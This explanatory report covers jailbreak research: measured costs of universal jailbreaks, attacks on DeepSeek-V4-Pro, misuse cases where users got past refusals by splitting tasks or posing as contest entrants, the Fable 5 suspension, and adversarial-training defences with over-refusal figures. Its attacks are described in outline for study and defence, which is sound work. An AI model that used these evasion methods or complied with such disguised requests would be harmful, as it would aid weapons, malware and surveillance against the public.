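| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | At least about $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | At least about $14,000 |

Of the attacks the expert chose, 77% were universal against Grok 4.5, compared with 6% of random ones. The expert had not tailored them to any system, so the difference reflects general knowledge of which techniques work. Random and expert attacks also tended to be strongest against the same systems and subjects, with a rank correlation of 0.93 between their average success rates across the two weaker systems and five subjects. A low-effort random search can therefore locate a system's weak areas, even though it greatly underestimates how many attacks a skilled person could build.

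A newer version is not always safer. The expert combinations included 10 universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 had at least as many as Grok 4.3 in each of the other four subjects. The security company F5 (2026) also ranked Grok 4.5 last and Fable 5 first in its own index in August.

#### What the dollar figures measure

The averages in the table are the total cost of the search divided by the number of jailbreaks found. Timm and colleagues also estimated the cost to an attacker who stops at the first success, accounting for the many successful combinations that are near-duplicates. They put the cost of a universal jailbreak for such an attacker at $102 to $206 on Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the subject. Both calculations assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software for combining and testing techniques.

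Random search found no universal jailbreak for biology on either system. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) states that $58 was enough to develop an attack that drew harmful information from Grok 4.5 in every subject. In biology, however, no combination reached the 75% standard.

The $14,000 figure for the two stronger systems is a statistical lower bound. If more than 0.3% of all combinations were universal jailbreaks, a random sample of 1,000 would have at least a 95% chance of including one. The sample included none, so Timm and colleagues assume that at most 0.3% work. An attacker would then have to try more than 300 combinations on average, which they estimate would cost about $14,200.

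The bound is the same for every system and subject in which they found nothing, including biology on Grok 4.5, because it depends on the size of the search. It therefore does not rank the systems that passed. Trying twice as many combinations without success would roughly double the bound without making the systems any safer.

FAR.AI's bound also applies only to attackers who pick combinations at random from this collection. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that revise their prompts based on the system's replies, because these cost too much to run on this scale. UK AISI's experts could revise their prompts, and they found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 within hours. At $500 an hour, ten hours of expert work would cost $5,000, well below FAR.AI's bound. The two results are compatible, especially since OpenAI blocked UK AISI's attacks before release. Together they suggest that GPT-5.6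 stops most recycled attacks but not a capable person who can experiment.

#### Errors in the judging

A reply counted as a success only if three automatic judges agreed that it was relevant, compliant and detailed enough. Timm and colleagues compared the judges' verdicts with human labels on 600 replies. The judges wrongly counted 2.3% of harmless replies as successes and missed 23.6% of real successes.

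These errors make the 75% standard much stricter in practice. If the judges missed successes at that rate for every attack, an attack that worked on all 72 goals would score about 76% on average and barely qualify. In biology they missed 33%, so a perfect attack would score about 67% and usually fail. The miss rate must vary between attacks, because ten combinations passed in biology on Grok 4.3. Still, the lack of universal jailbreaks for biology is weaker evidence of safety than the same result for cyber threats, where the judges missed only 11%.

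Undetected successful attacks are unlikely to explain the gap between the two pairs of systems. In an earlier check, human reviewers found no successful attacks in 100 random replies from GPT-5.5 or in 100 from Claude Opus 4.7. The settings did not favour the stronger pair either. More reasoning generally makes a model harder to jailbreak, and Timm and colleagues first screened Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at a medium level of reasoning and the other two at the highest available.

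A system without a universal jailbreak can still fail on individual requests. Franco's adaptive tree search succeeded on about 5% of harmful intents against Fable 5. That rate is far below FAR.AI's standard, but it could be enough for someone who needs only one answer.

### DeepSeek-V4-Pro

FAR.AI's May 2026 test of DeepSeek-V4-Pro shows that an attack can take little effort when someone else has already developed it. Struppek and colleagues used three attacks on the model through DeepSeek's official online service.

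| Attack | What the attacker controlled | Time needed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model | User's prompt | About 15 minutes | 100% |
| Claim of special authority | User's prompt and system message | About 45 minutes | 99.6% |
| Supplied start of the reply | User's prompt, system message and start of the reply | About 150 minutes | 99.6% |

The quickest attack was a prompt that someone had shared on social media for use against DeepSeek-V3.2, and it worked on the new model without changes. Testing the new model with this prompt before release would have exposed the weakness, which the direct requests did not reveal because the model refused all of them.

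The jailbroken model also kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had judged the model about eight months behind the leading models in capability, so an attacker would give up some quality by using it instead of a better-protected system.

All three attacks went through a service that DeepSeek controls and could have protected with filters, so open weights do not explain why they succeeded. Open weights do make the weakness last longer, because people who have downloaded the model can keep using the same jailbreak indefinitely, even if DeepSeek changes its service.

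### Separating the product from its safety training

A successful jailbreak proves that every layer of a product, including the model's training, failed on those requests. When an attack fails, an outside tester usually cannot tell whether the model refused or a classifier intervened. FAR.AI's results for Fable 5 are an example, because Anthropic's classifiers pass cyber requests to Claude Opus 4.8, an older model. A failed jailbreak on a cyber request may therefore never have tested Fable 5's own training. Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for Opus 4.8 either, but that system has its own safeguards.

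Anthropic also releases the same underlying model in two forms. According to its *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Claude Fable 5.1 is for general use and has extra safeguards, while Claude Mythos 5.1 has a different level of protection. Attacking both with the same methods and budget would show how much the extra safeguards contribute, but isolating the effect of safety training requires comparing models that differ only in their training.

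Developers can test the layers separately, and OpenAI has published some results. In its tests of GPT-5.5's biological safeguards, persistent experts could get the model itself to fail, but a separate classifier caught the most serious jailbreaks. The launch version blocked all the serious jailbreaks that testers had verified. An outsider who saw only those blocked attacks could easily have credited the model's training instead of the classifier.

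OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed to refuse 41% of the requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, yet Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for the full product. Classifiers may explain much of the difference, but the attacks also differed, and OpenAI designs its fixed jailbreak tests to defeat earlier models.

The rise to 91.5% for GPT-6 Astra is more informative about training, because OpenAI attributes it to new training techniques and reports it separately from the classifiers. But Astra also differs from Sol in general capabilities and other training, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from the new techniques.

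## What misuse reports and the Fable 5 episode show

Evaluators attack a system to test its protections. People who misuse AI want something from it, such as working malware. If a model refuses, they can reword the request, split it up or take it to another company's model. AI companies describe some of these people in threat reports, the main public record of how real attackers respond to refusals.

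### How users got past refusals

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one case, a group in northern Yemen wanted guidance software for a rocket and two missile programmes. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of its requests, but the group got help with others by hiding the software's purpose and splitting the work across sessions so that no single one revealed it. The group then test-fired a guided rocket. The test appears to have failed, and the group asked Claude why within hours. Anthropic discovered the group through its own investigations into suspected weapons work and banned the accounts, but the group had already built simulation tools that work without Claude.

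Another case concerns an Iranian developer of spying tools for use against people in Iran. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests. The safeguards worked less consistently when the developer broke the project into small, harmless-looking tasks. The resulting tools included a program that records keystrokes, takes screenshots and steals browser credentials. Anthropic saw the developer build and test these tools but did not see them used, so the number of victims is unknown. Anthropic does not explain how it noticed the activity.

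In November 2025, Google reported a simpler deception. An attacker asked its Gemini model to find weaknesses in a compromised system, and Gemini declined. The attacker then claimed to be competing in a capture-the-flag contest, in which people practise breaking into systems, and Gemini gave useful help. According to Google, the attacker kept using this pretext for several weeks, including for phishing.

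A reward that ranks replies correctly would not prevent these failures. A labeller who sees one ordinary web-development task should prefer the helpful reply, even if someone later uses the code in malware. Similarly, if 2% of the people who mention a contest are lying, refusing them all turns away 49 honest users for every attacker. In both cases, the model lacks information about the user that no label on a single prompt could supply.

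A case from China looks more like experimental jailbreaks. Claude refused a police-linked user's request for a report on suppressing unrest. After further prompting, it produced guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for "control". The reward may have been wrong for the new prompts, or training may have pushed too weakly towards refusal. Anthropic's description is too brief to tell which.

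Some attackers search systematically. An AI lab trying to copy Claude's hidden reasoning sent more than 12,000 test requests, each using a different technique. Most failed, but the lab used the successful techniques in a larger operation. The lab wanted to train a competing model, so this is not evidence about requests for dangerous information.

Attackers can also switch to a different model. In May 2026, Anthropic's biological safety classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application on making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Anthropic traced the request to a platform serving dozens of life scientists. The platform's developers had built a way to send a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse. They regained access to Claude within days of being banned.

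### The suspension of Fable 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, the less protected version of the same model, to selected security partners. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way past Fable 5's cyber safeguards, and this jailbreak led to Fable 5's suspension.

*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the finding. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also described it to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) reports that at least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

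On 12 June, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without government approval. The order applied both inside the United States and abroad, including to Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, as *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026) also reported.

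These dates and the terms of the order are well established. Other parts of the story come largely from unnamed people on each side, who spoke to Axios or to Herrera and Nolan.

| Disputed point | Anthropic's side | The government's side |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | A call on 12 June set a 90-minute deadline and gave no details of the threat | Officials had already spent hours that day asking Anthropic to withdraw the model |
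| Seriousness | The jailbreak was simple, and other models could do the same things | The jailbreak gave access to dangerous cyber abilities |
| Anthropic's response | The company explained why the finding revealed no flaw in Fable 5's safeguards | The company dismissed the finding when it should have fixed it or paused access |

### What the jailbreak produced

Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and described it in her company's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. Amazon's researchers gave Fable 5 open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. The model refused to review the code for security problems but complied when asked to repair it. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the repairs.

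Moussouris argues that this is ordinary defensive work. Kahn (2026) points out in *Fortune* that the model had to find the flaws before it could repair them, so an attacker could use the same approach to look for weaknesses.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (12 June 2026) described the results in Amazon's report as a small number of minor, previously known vulnerabilities. On 30 June, the company added that in one case Fable 5 had produced code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. It also reported that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 had found the same vulnerabilities in the same tests, and that every model it tried could produce the exploit code, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5. On this evidence, the results gave attackers nothing they could not get from weaker models.

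The comparison does not show what the technique could do with harder targets. If weaker models find the same flaws as Fable 5, those flaws are so easy to find that they can't show any difference between the models. A better test would use flaws that only a model as capable as Mythos can find. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos. It also says CAISI tested the safeguards from before and after the incident and agreed both were extraordinarily strong.

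Much of the public case therefore depends on Anthropic's account and on an expert it chose. Moussouris wrote in June that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read Amazon's report. She told *The Atlantic* that Anthropic was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026).

The episode reveals little about the reward used to train Fable 5. The first refusal could have come from the model or a separate safety classifier. Anthropic responded by adding a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless coding requests. Moussouris had predicted that any attempted fix would make the model less useful for defence.

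### Rating the severity of a jailbreak

The dispute was hard to resolve partly because the industry had no agreed way to rate jailbreaks. After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a draft scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. CJS scores a jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | What earns a low score | What earns a high score |
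|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools can do the same | The output matches expert work or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | The technique works on one vulnerability | The technique works on many targets or types of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | An attack takes skilled prompting and many attempts | An attack works on the first or second attempt |
| Discoverability | Finding the technique takes months of specialist work | The technique is already public |

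The sum of the scores determines a level from CJS-0 (for information only) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If "several" meant four, a CJS-4 jailbreak would be 64 times as serious as a CJS-1. Assessors may raise the calculated level but not lower it. They might raise it if a narrow jailbreak revealed an unknown critical flaw in widely used software.

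A jailbreak with zero capability gain is rated CJS-0 regardless of its other scores. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious software vulnerability from 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover it in December 2021 would have been severe, but the same jailbreak would rate CJS-0 today because ordinary scanners already detect the flaw.

Amazon's jailbreak would also rate CJS-0 if weaker models could do everything it made possible. But the technique was easy to find and fairly easy to use, so even a small capability gain over those models would add high scores on other axes. The rating therefore depends heavily on whether weaker models could do the same things, which is hardest to judge for a new model whose abilities outsiders have barely tested.

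The changing baseline is also a problem for safety training that relies on a fixed set of preference data. A label that marks a reply as harmful may be right when a developer collects it but wrong a year later, once the same help is widely available.

In an analysis published while Fable 5 was still offline, CNAS proposed that CAISI and the US National Security Agency (NSA) run a permanent process for handling jailbreaks. They would reproduce each reported attack, test it on other companies' models and rate its severity. Based on that rating, the government would choose a response, from patching the jailbreak to limiting the model to verified users or cutting off public access. It could also strengthen the systems that attackers were likely to target. Testing the attack on other models would have addressed the main technical dispute over Fable 5.

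CNAS's four axes are universality, depth, the danger of what the jailbreak unlocks, and how many people can obtain or reproduce it. Depth describes whether a jailbreak works for a single exchange, a longer conversation or an extended agent task. Anthropic's scale has no separate axis for depth.

A developer that rates jailbreaks of its own product has a commercial reason to give low scores. The rule against lowering a calculated level does not stop the developer from giving low scores before the level is calculated. Government agencies can have preferences too. Herrera and Nolan cite a *Washington Post* report that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5's release. Ratings by either a developer or an agency would be more credible if outsiders could repeat the tests.

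### Whether the suspension was proportionate

Critics argued that the order took a useful tool from defenders while attackers could get the same help elsewhere. Kahn reports that about 100 cybersecurity professionals signed an open letter calling for the order's withdrawal. Anthropic added that no developer can currently rule out narrow jailbreaks, so applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. Charlie Bullock of the research organisation LawAI raised a legal objection, telling Herrera and Nolan that the order relied on powers never designed for publicly accessible AI systems.

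The case for the order rests on what officials knew on 12 June. Anthropic had said that models of the Mythos class were too dangerous for general release, and Fable 5's safeguards made its release acceptable. Researchers at a credible company had got past some of those safeguards within days, using a simple method. Officials could not yet know how far the method extended. A suspension is also easier to reverse than a major cyberattack. An administration official told Axios that other models did not pose the same threat because none had surpassed the bar that Mythos set.

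This reasoning justifies a short pause for testing better than it justifies 18 days of export controls. Anthropic had already said on 12 June that GPT-5.5 could produce similar results, and testers could have checked that claim quickly. A rule based on nationality was also poorly suited to the risk, because an American criminal could have used the jailbreak as easily as a foreign one.

The order is a poor measure of how severe the jailbreak was, since officials already distrusted Anthropic for other reasons. Herrera and Nolan report that the company had added about 50 organisations to a government-approved list of Mythos users. Officials suspected one of those organisations of having ties to China.

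### Misuse that reports miss

Developers can report only the misuse they detect, and they choose which cases to publish. Anthropic describes its published cases as the most notable and novel, not as typical. Nobody can estimate the total amount of misuse without knowing what share of it a developer detects. Thirty detected cases would imply about three missed ones if the developer catches 90%, and 270 if it catches 10%.

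Some detections depend on outside help. Anthropic found a Russian influence operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from investigators, and one in Kenya after a tip from OpenAI. Detected cases probably over-represent careless attackers. In its discussion of biological misuse, Anthropic notes that sophisticated users can make harmful work look like legitimate research. When people run open-weight models on their own computers, the developer has no records to examine.

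Developers also see little of what happens after a user takes the results elsewhere. A consultant used Claude to design a phone surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards for Mali's state intelligence service. Anthropic banned the account, but the system runs on local models and remained in use.

Anthropic found no misuse of Fable or Mythos-class models in the nine months covered, apart from one case of illicit copying. The models' safeguards may partly explain this, but Fable 5 was publicly available for only about two of those months. Attackers may also have chosen less protected models. One researcher who was planning experiments to adapt bird flu to mammals worked entirely with two of Anthropic's weakest models, because classifiers blocked such work on the stronger ones.

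The publicity an incident receives is a poor guide to the harm it causes. The Fable 5 jailbreak has no known victims, yet it led to the withdrawal of a major model. Anthropic's threat report describes criminals who used Claude while stealing over a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records. It also describes a network of dating apps whose Claude-powered personas talked to at least 25,000 people while the apps claimed that every profile was human. The operators did not need a jailbreak, and Claude stayed in character in nearly all the exchanges Anthropic sampled because the instructions looked like ordinary role play.

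## Training experiments that include an attacker

The users in Anthropic's threat reports changed their approach after a refusal. In adversarial training, a developer runs a similar search for attacks during training, so that the model learns from those that currently work on it. This addresses the problem that preference data stay fixed while attackers adapt.

### The inner search and the outer step

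Training of this kind is the robust optimisation that Nasr and colleagues contrasted with training on stored attacks. If L(θ, a) is again the loss of a model with weights θ on attack a, and A is the set of attacks that the developer's search may try, the goal is to find the weights that solve a minimax problem:

min over θ of [ max over a in A of L(θ, a) ]

The inner step searches for the attack that causes the highest loss with the current weights, and the outer step updates the weights to reduce that loss.

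Suppose the forgery request can be worded plainly, as fiction or in code, and the current model complies with these wordings 1%, 30% and 12% of the time, respectively. The inner search picks the fictional wording, and the outer step trains the model to refuse it. Compliance with the fictional wording falls to 2%, but the change in weights also raises compliance with the encoded wording to 14%, so the next search picks that one. A developer who used only a stored list of fictional prompts would keep training against the fictional wording and would not notice that compliance with the encoded wording had risen.

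Solving the minimax problem would protect the model only against attacks in A, and in practice the search for attacks misses some of those. If it finds wordings that work 5% of the time but misses others that work 40% of the time, training may not protect the model against the more effective ones. If A contains only harmful requests, a model that refuses everything has no loss but is useless, so developers also include harmless requests, some worded to look harmful.

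### Lessons from image classifiers and Go

Researchers first tested training against an attacker on image classifiers. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that the problem of making these classifiers robust has remained largely unsolved for a decade, and concludes that training may not make models fully resistant to jailbreaks either.

Programs that play the board game Go are a cleaner test because the rules determine who won, so the reward is exact, and an attacker can only make legal moves. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, plays far better than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an adversary that beat KataGo in 97% of games, even though it loses to amateurs. The adversary got KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small group and then captured the ring.

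KataGo's developer added positions like these to its training, and the original adversary stopped winning. The researchers then trained the adversary further against the updated program. The retrained adversary won 47% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions before each move, and 17.5% when KataGo searched 100,000.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences: the stored positions, nine rounds of alternating attack and defence, and a different type of neural network (a vision transformer). They trained new adversaries against each finished program.

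| Defended program | Positions searched per move | Adversary's win rate | Adversary's training compute relative to the program's |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023, stored positions | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, May 2024, more stored positions | 65,536 | 56% | – |
| Nine rounds, last adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Nine rounds, separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% | Under 5% |
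| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | – |

In the nine-round experiment, each new version of the program quickly learned to win more than 95% of its games against the adversary it trained on, but it still lost to the next adversary, usually through a slightly different ring. Human players find the differences between these rings trivial. The adversary in the first row, however, discovered something new, a way to make KataGo give away two stones for no reason.

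The defences made attacks harder. The separately trained adversary won only 4% of games against the program trained over nine rounds when that program searched 4,096 positions per move, and further training had stopped improving the adversary's win rate. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* suggests that much more adversarial training might make attacks impractical to find.

The reward was exact, so these failures cannot come from a reward that ranks outcomes wrongly. They fit much better with gaps in what the program encountered during training. Tseng and colleagues suspect that a program that learns by playing against itself explores too few kinds of position. This implies that correcting every preference label for a language model would not by itself stop an attacker who searches for unfamiliar prompts.

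### Attackers and defenders trained together

The most direct way to apply the minimax problem to language models is to search for attack text during training. *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* (2025) trained Llama 3 8B against optimised strings of 20 tokens added to harmful requests. At test time, strings of 120 tokens succeeded 1% of the time with one search method and 15% with another. Protection can therefore extend to longer attacks of the same form, though these are a much easier test than a new kind of attack.

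A language model can also write the attacks. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) trains one model as both attacker and defender, a method called Self-RedTeam. The attacker rewrites plain requests, half of them harmful and half harmless, while keeping their intent. The defender answers the rewritten requests. A judge model rewards the defender for avoiding harmful replies, refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, and gives the attacker the opposite reward. Reinforcement learning updates both roles, so later attacks target the updated defender.

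Liu and colleagues prove that if this game reaches a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone, the defender's reply to every prompt scores at least zero, which the judge counts as safe. The defender can always refuse and score zero, so its equilibrium score cannot be negative. The attacker would switch to any prompt that led to a negative score, so no such prompt can exist at equilibrium. But if the judge gives a harmful reply a positive score, the equilibrium may include that reply, so even perfect adversarial training does not correct a misspecified reward. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that real training is unlikely to reach an exact equilibrium.

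On Qwen 2.5 14B, training that included an attacker reduced the success rate of stored jailbreaks from the WildJailbreak dataset from 74.2% to 37.2%. The same training against stored attacks reduced it only to 50.5%. On DAN, another fixed set, the two methods had nearly the same attack success rates, at 10.6% and 10.4%.

Liu and colleagues also tested the finished model against attacks that adapt to it. The success rate of PAIR, which rewrites a prompt after each failure, fell from 21.8% to 10.8%, but that of X-Teaming, which plans whole conversations, fell only from 76% to 66%. They used fixed test sets to compare training against a live attacker with training on stored attacks, so the live attacker's advantage remains unproven against adaptive attacks.

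Over-refusal increased only slightly, with compliance on harmless requests disguised as harmful ones falling from 99.2% to 96.9%. Preserving the quality of ordinary conversation required mixing in ordinary examples. These raised the model's win rate in a chat comparison from 21.0% to 38.1%, but also raised the WildJailbreak success rate from 27.2% to the final 37.2%.

#### Separate models and a better judge

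Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, object to using one model as both attacker and defender and to giving the two roles exactly opposed rewards. A model that learns to write attacks may become less safe as a defender. An attacker that gains whenever the defender loses can also win by making the defender produce gibberish. Their method, AdvGame, trains two separate models. It rewards the attacker when the defender helps with a harmful request or refuses a harmless one. A judge compares pairs of replies instead of scoring each alone, and both models learn through a version of DPO that uses newly generated pairs.

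The researchers then attacked the finished Qwen 2.5 7B models with PAIR, with a tree search called TAP, and with GCG, which uses the model's weights to optimise a string of tokens.

| Adaptive attack | Original model | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 45.0% | 37.2% | 7.2% |
| TAP | 48.8% | 40.3% | 10.0% |
| GCG | 61.6% | 23.4% | 25.3% |

AdvGame's training attacks were readable text, so GCG's unreadable strings are the best test of generalisation here. They succeeded on a quarter of requests, whereas precomputed attacks on the same model succeeded only 4.7% of the time. Self-RedTeam looks weaker here than in Liu and colleagues' own test, where PAIR's success rate fell from 30.5% to 18.5% on the same base model. The different starting rates show that the two tests used different settings.

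On Qwen, AdvGame left general knowledge unchanged and reduced compliance with disguised harmless requests from 100% to 94.4%. On Llama 3.1 8B, it cut the PAIR attack's success rate from 42.5% to 9.1%, but compliance with those harmless requests fell from 98.8% to 69.9%. The same Llama model improved from 84.4% to 88.0% on XSTest, another over-refusal test, so a single benchmark can miss an increase in over-refusal.

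Paulus and colleagues also tested the contribution of each part of the method on Qwen. WildJailbreak attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against the model trained with the full method, 16.6% when the attacker did not improve during training, and 30.8% when the judge scored replies one at a time. Improving the reward therefore mattered more than improving the attacker, at least on fixed tests. Neither comparison included an attacker that adapted to the finished model.

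Even the adaptive tests used standard attacks at their default settings. Nasr and colleagues broke Circuit Breakers and MetaSecAlign with attacks designed around each defence. AdvGame and Self-RedTeam have not passed an equally demanding test.

### Latent adversarial training

Searching for attacks can cost far more than defending against them. In Tseng and colleagues' nine rounds, it took 18 times as much computing. Latent adversarial training (LAT) makes the search cheaper by changing the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while reading a prompt, instead of the prompt itself. These numbers vary continuously, so calculus gives the direction in which to change them. With δ as the change and ε as its largest permitted size, each round has two steps:

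inner search: choose δ, no larger than ε, to make a harmful reply as likely as possible

outer step: change the weights to make a refusal likely despite δ

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, applied this to four layers of Llama 3 8B and made similar changes to the model's numerical representation of the input text. The training data contained harmful requests but no jailbreak text, so all the attacks in the table were new to the model.

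| Attack on Llama 3 8B | Original model | Ordinary refusal training | With LAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Start of the reply supplied | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many examples in the prompt, plus GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

Ordinary refusal training accounts for much of the improvement, but it made the model more vulnerable to the PAIR attack. Latent adversarial training (LAT) took nine times as much computation as refusal training. R2D2, a method that searches for attack text during training, took over 6,500 times as much on Llama 2. The score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 63.8% to 61.3%.

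PAIR and GCG search for prompts that work on a particular target model, so they are harder tests than a fixed list of prompts. The researchers also jailbroke the finished model by hand, although they describe this as relatively difficult.

Studies of LAT disagree sharply about over-refusal. Sheshadri and colleagues report 99.8% compliance with harmless requests written in the style of the harmful ones. When Liu and colleagues tested LAT, compliance on XSTest fell from 92.4% to 0.4% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 94.8% to 55.2% for Qwen 2.5 7B. XSTest contains harmless questions that sound dangerous, which may explain part of the gap. The models also differ, and Liu and colleagues were testing a competitor to their own method. A developer would have to measure over-refusal again for each new model.

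The inner search above also depends on a chosen harmful reply. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026) removes that choice so that training covers a wider range of failures, and reports better robustness without a loss of usefulness. In an earlier comparison by Sheshadri and colleagues, a version without a target did about as well as the targeted one against some attacks and much worse against others.

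### Deliberative alignment

A model can also learn the rules its judges apply. *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how OpenAI taught its safety policies to its o-series reasoning models. OpenAI first trained a model to be helpful, without safety data. It then gave the model safety prompts along with the relevant written policy and recorded the model's reasoning and answers. A reward model with access to the policies filtered these records. OpenAI then removed the policy text from the prompts and trained the model on the remaining records, so the model had to recall the policy itself. Finally, OpenAI trained the model with reinforcement learning, using the same reward model to score its answers.

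Training with this method does not include a search for attacks. OpenAI reports that o1 resisted jailbreaks from the StrongREJECT benchmark better than GPT-4o and two competitors' models, and refused fewer harmless prompts on XSTest. Since o1 was also a more capable model that reasoned before answering, the comparison does not isolate the effect of learning the policies. The benchmark prompts are not adapted to the finished model, so the results do not establish whether the gain would hold against an attacker who tailors prompts to it.

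In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) applied deliberative alignment to small open models, using larger reasoning models to produce most of the worked examples. The trained models sometimes reasoned about safety and then gave a harmful answer anyway. When the researchers sampled eight replies to each prompt, the models answered safely more than half the time on many of the prompts that had produced a harmful reply.

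Training had also changed the model less on harmful replies than on safe ones, as measured by the KL divergence between the trained model and its original version, averaged over the prompt and reply. Training that was correct but too weak explains this better than training that pushed the model in the wrong direction. When replies were chosen for having the internal representation least like the original model's, attack success fell by an average of 28% to 35% across three benchmarks, but scores in mathematics and general knowledge also fell, by 8% and 11%.

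A poor teacher model did much more damage. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model lost 48% to 57% of its general ability when a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model supplied the examples.

More time to reason can make a model more robust even without adversarial training. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) tested this with OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, which had no adversarial training for the tasks. In many cases the attack success rate fell towards zero as reasoning time increased, though some attacks did not weaken. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) found the same benefit in open models, but only while the reasoning stayed hidden. When attackers could access it, longer reasoning consistently made the models less robust.

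### Training models to retract harmful text

Qi and colleagues' work on shallow safety training showed that once a model has begun a harmful reply, there may be little to stop it. In *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback*, Sel, Keshava and colleagues (2026) train models to retract such text. The model states the kind of violation and the number of tokens to delete. Software deletes those tokens before the user sees them, and the model continues from there.

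The researchers first inserted harmful passages into 300,000 safe answers and trained models to delete those passages. They then used reinforcement learning to train on the models' own mistakes, with a language model as critic.

| What the model does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Writes safe text and retracts nothing | +1 |
| Writes harmful text and retracts nothing | −1 |
| Retracts harmful text and continues well | +1 |
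| Retracts harmful text but continues unsafely or poorly | −0.2 |
| Retracts text that was harmless | −0.5 |

This reward is misspecified in places. A reply that is still harmful after a retraction can score −0.2, while a harmless reply with an unnecessary deletion scores −0.5. Nothing in the results suggests that the models exploited this error. A flat refusal of a harmless request also earns the full +1, because it contains no violation. Sel and colleagues report no over-refusal benchmark, so the effect of rewarding these refusals is unknown.

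On Llama 3 8B, the success rate of attacks that insert harmful text partway through a reply fell from 81% to 3%, and that of ordinary harmful requests fell from 27% to 1%. The inserted-text attack closely resembles the training data. The success rate of GCG, which does not, also fell, from 65.6% to 4.7% on AdvBench requests. Scores on four tests of knowledge and reasoning stayed within half a point of the original model's. With a critic that was right only 82% of the time, ordinary harmful requests succeeded 2% to 4% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 1% to 2% with the original critic.

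Sel and colleagues included an attacker that adapted to the defence. The attacker optimised its strings both to produce harmful text and to suppress the model's retraction commands, and it succeeded 4.7% of the time. This is better evidence than a fixed test, but it covers only one attack method. When the researchers blocked the commands directly, the success rate on ordinary harmful requests rose from 1% to 18%, compared with 24% for the original model. Anyone running their own copy of an open-weight model could block the commands too, or read the deleted text.

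### Automated attackers at OpenAI

OpenAI has described the most explicit version of the minimax loop at a large developer. Its *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) concerns a browser agent that reads web pages and acts for the user. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train an attacker that learns from its own successes and failures. The company told ITPro that it keeps retraining the agent against its best attacker, "prioritizing the attacks where the target agents currently fail". Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI also said prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved.

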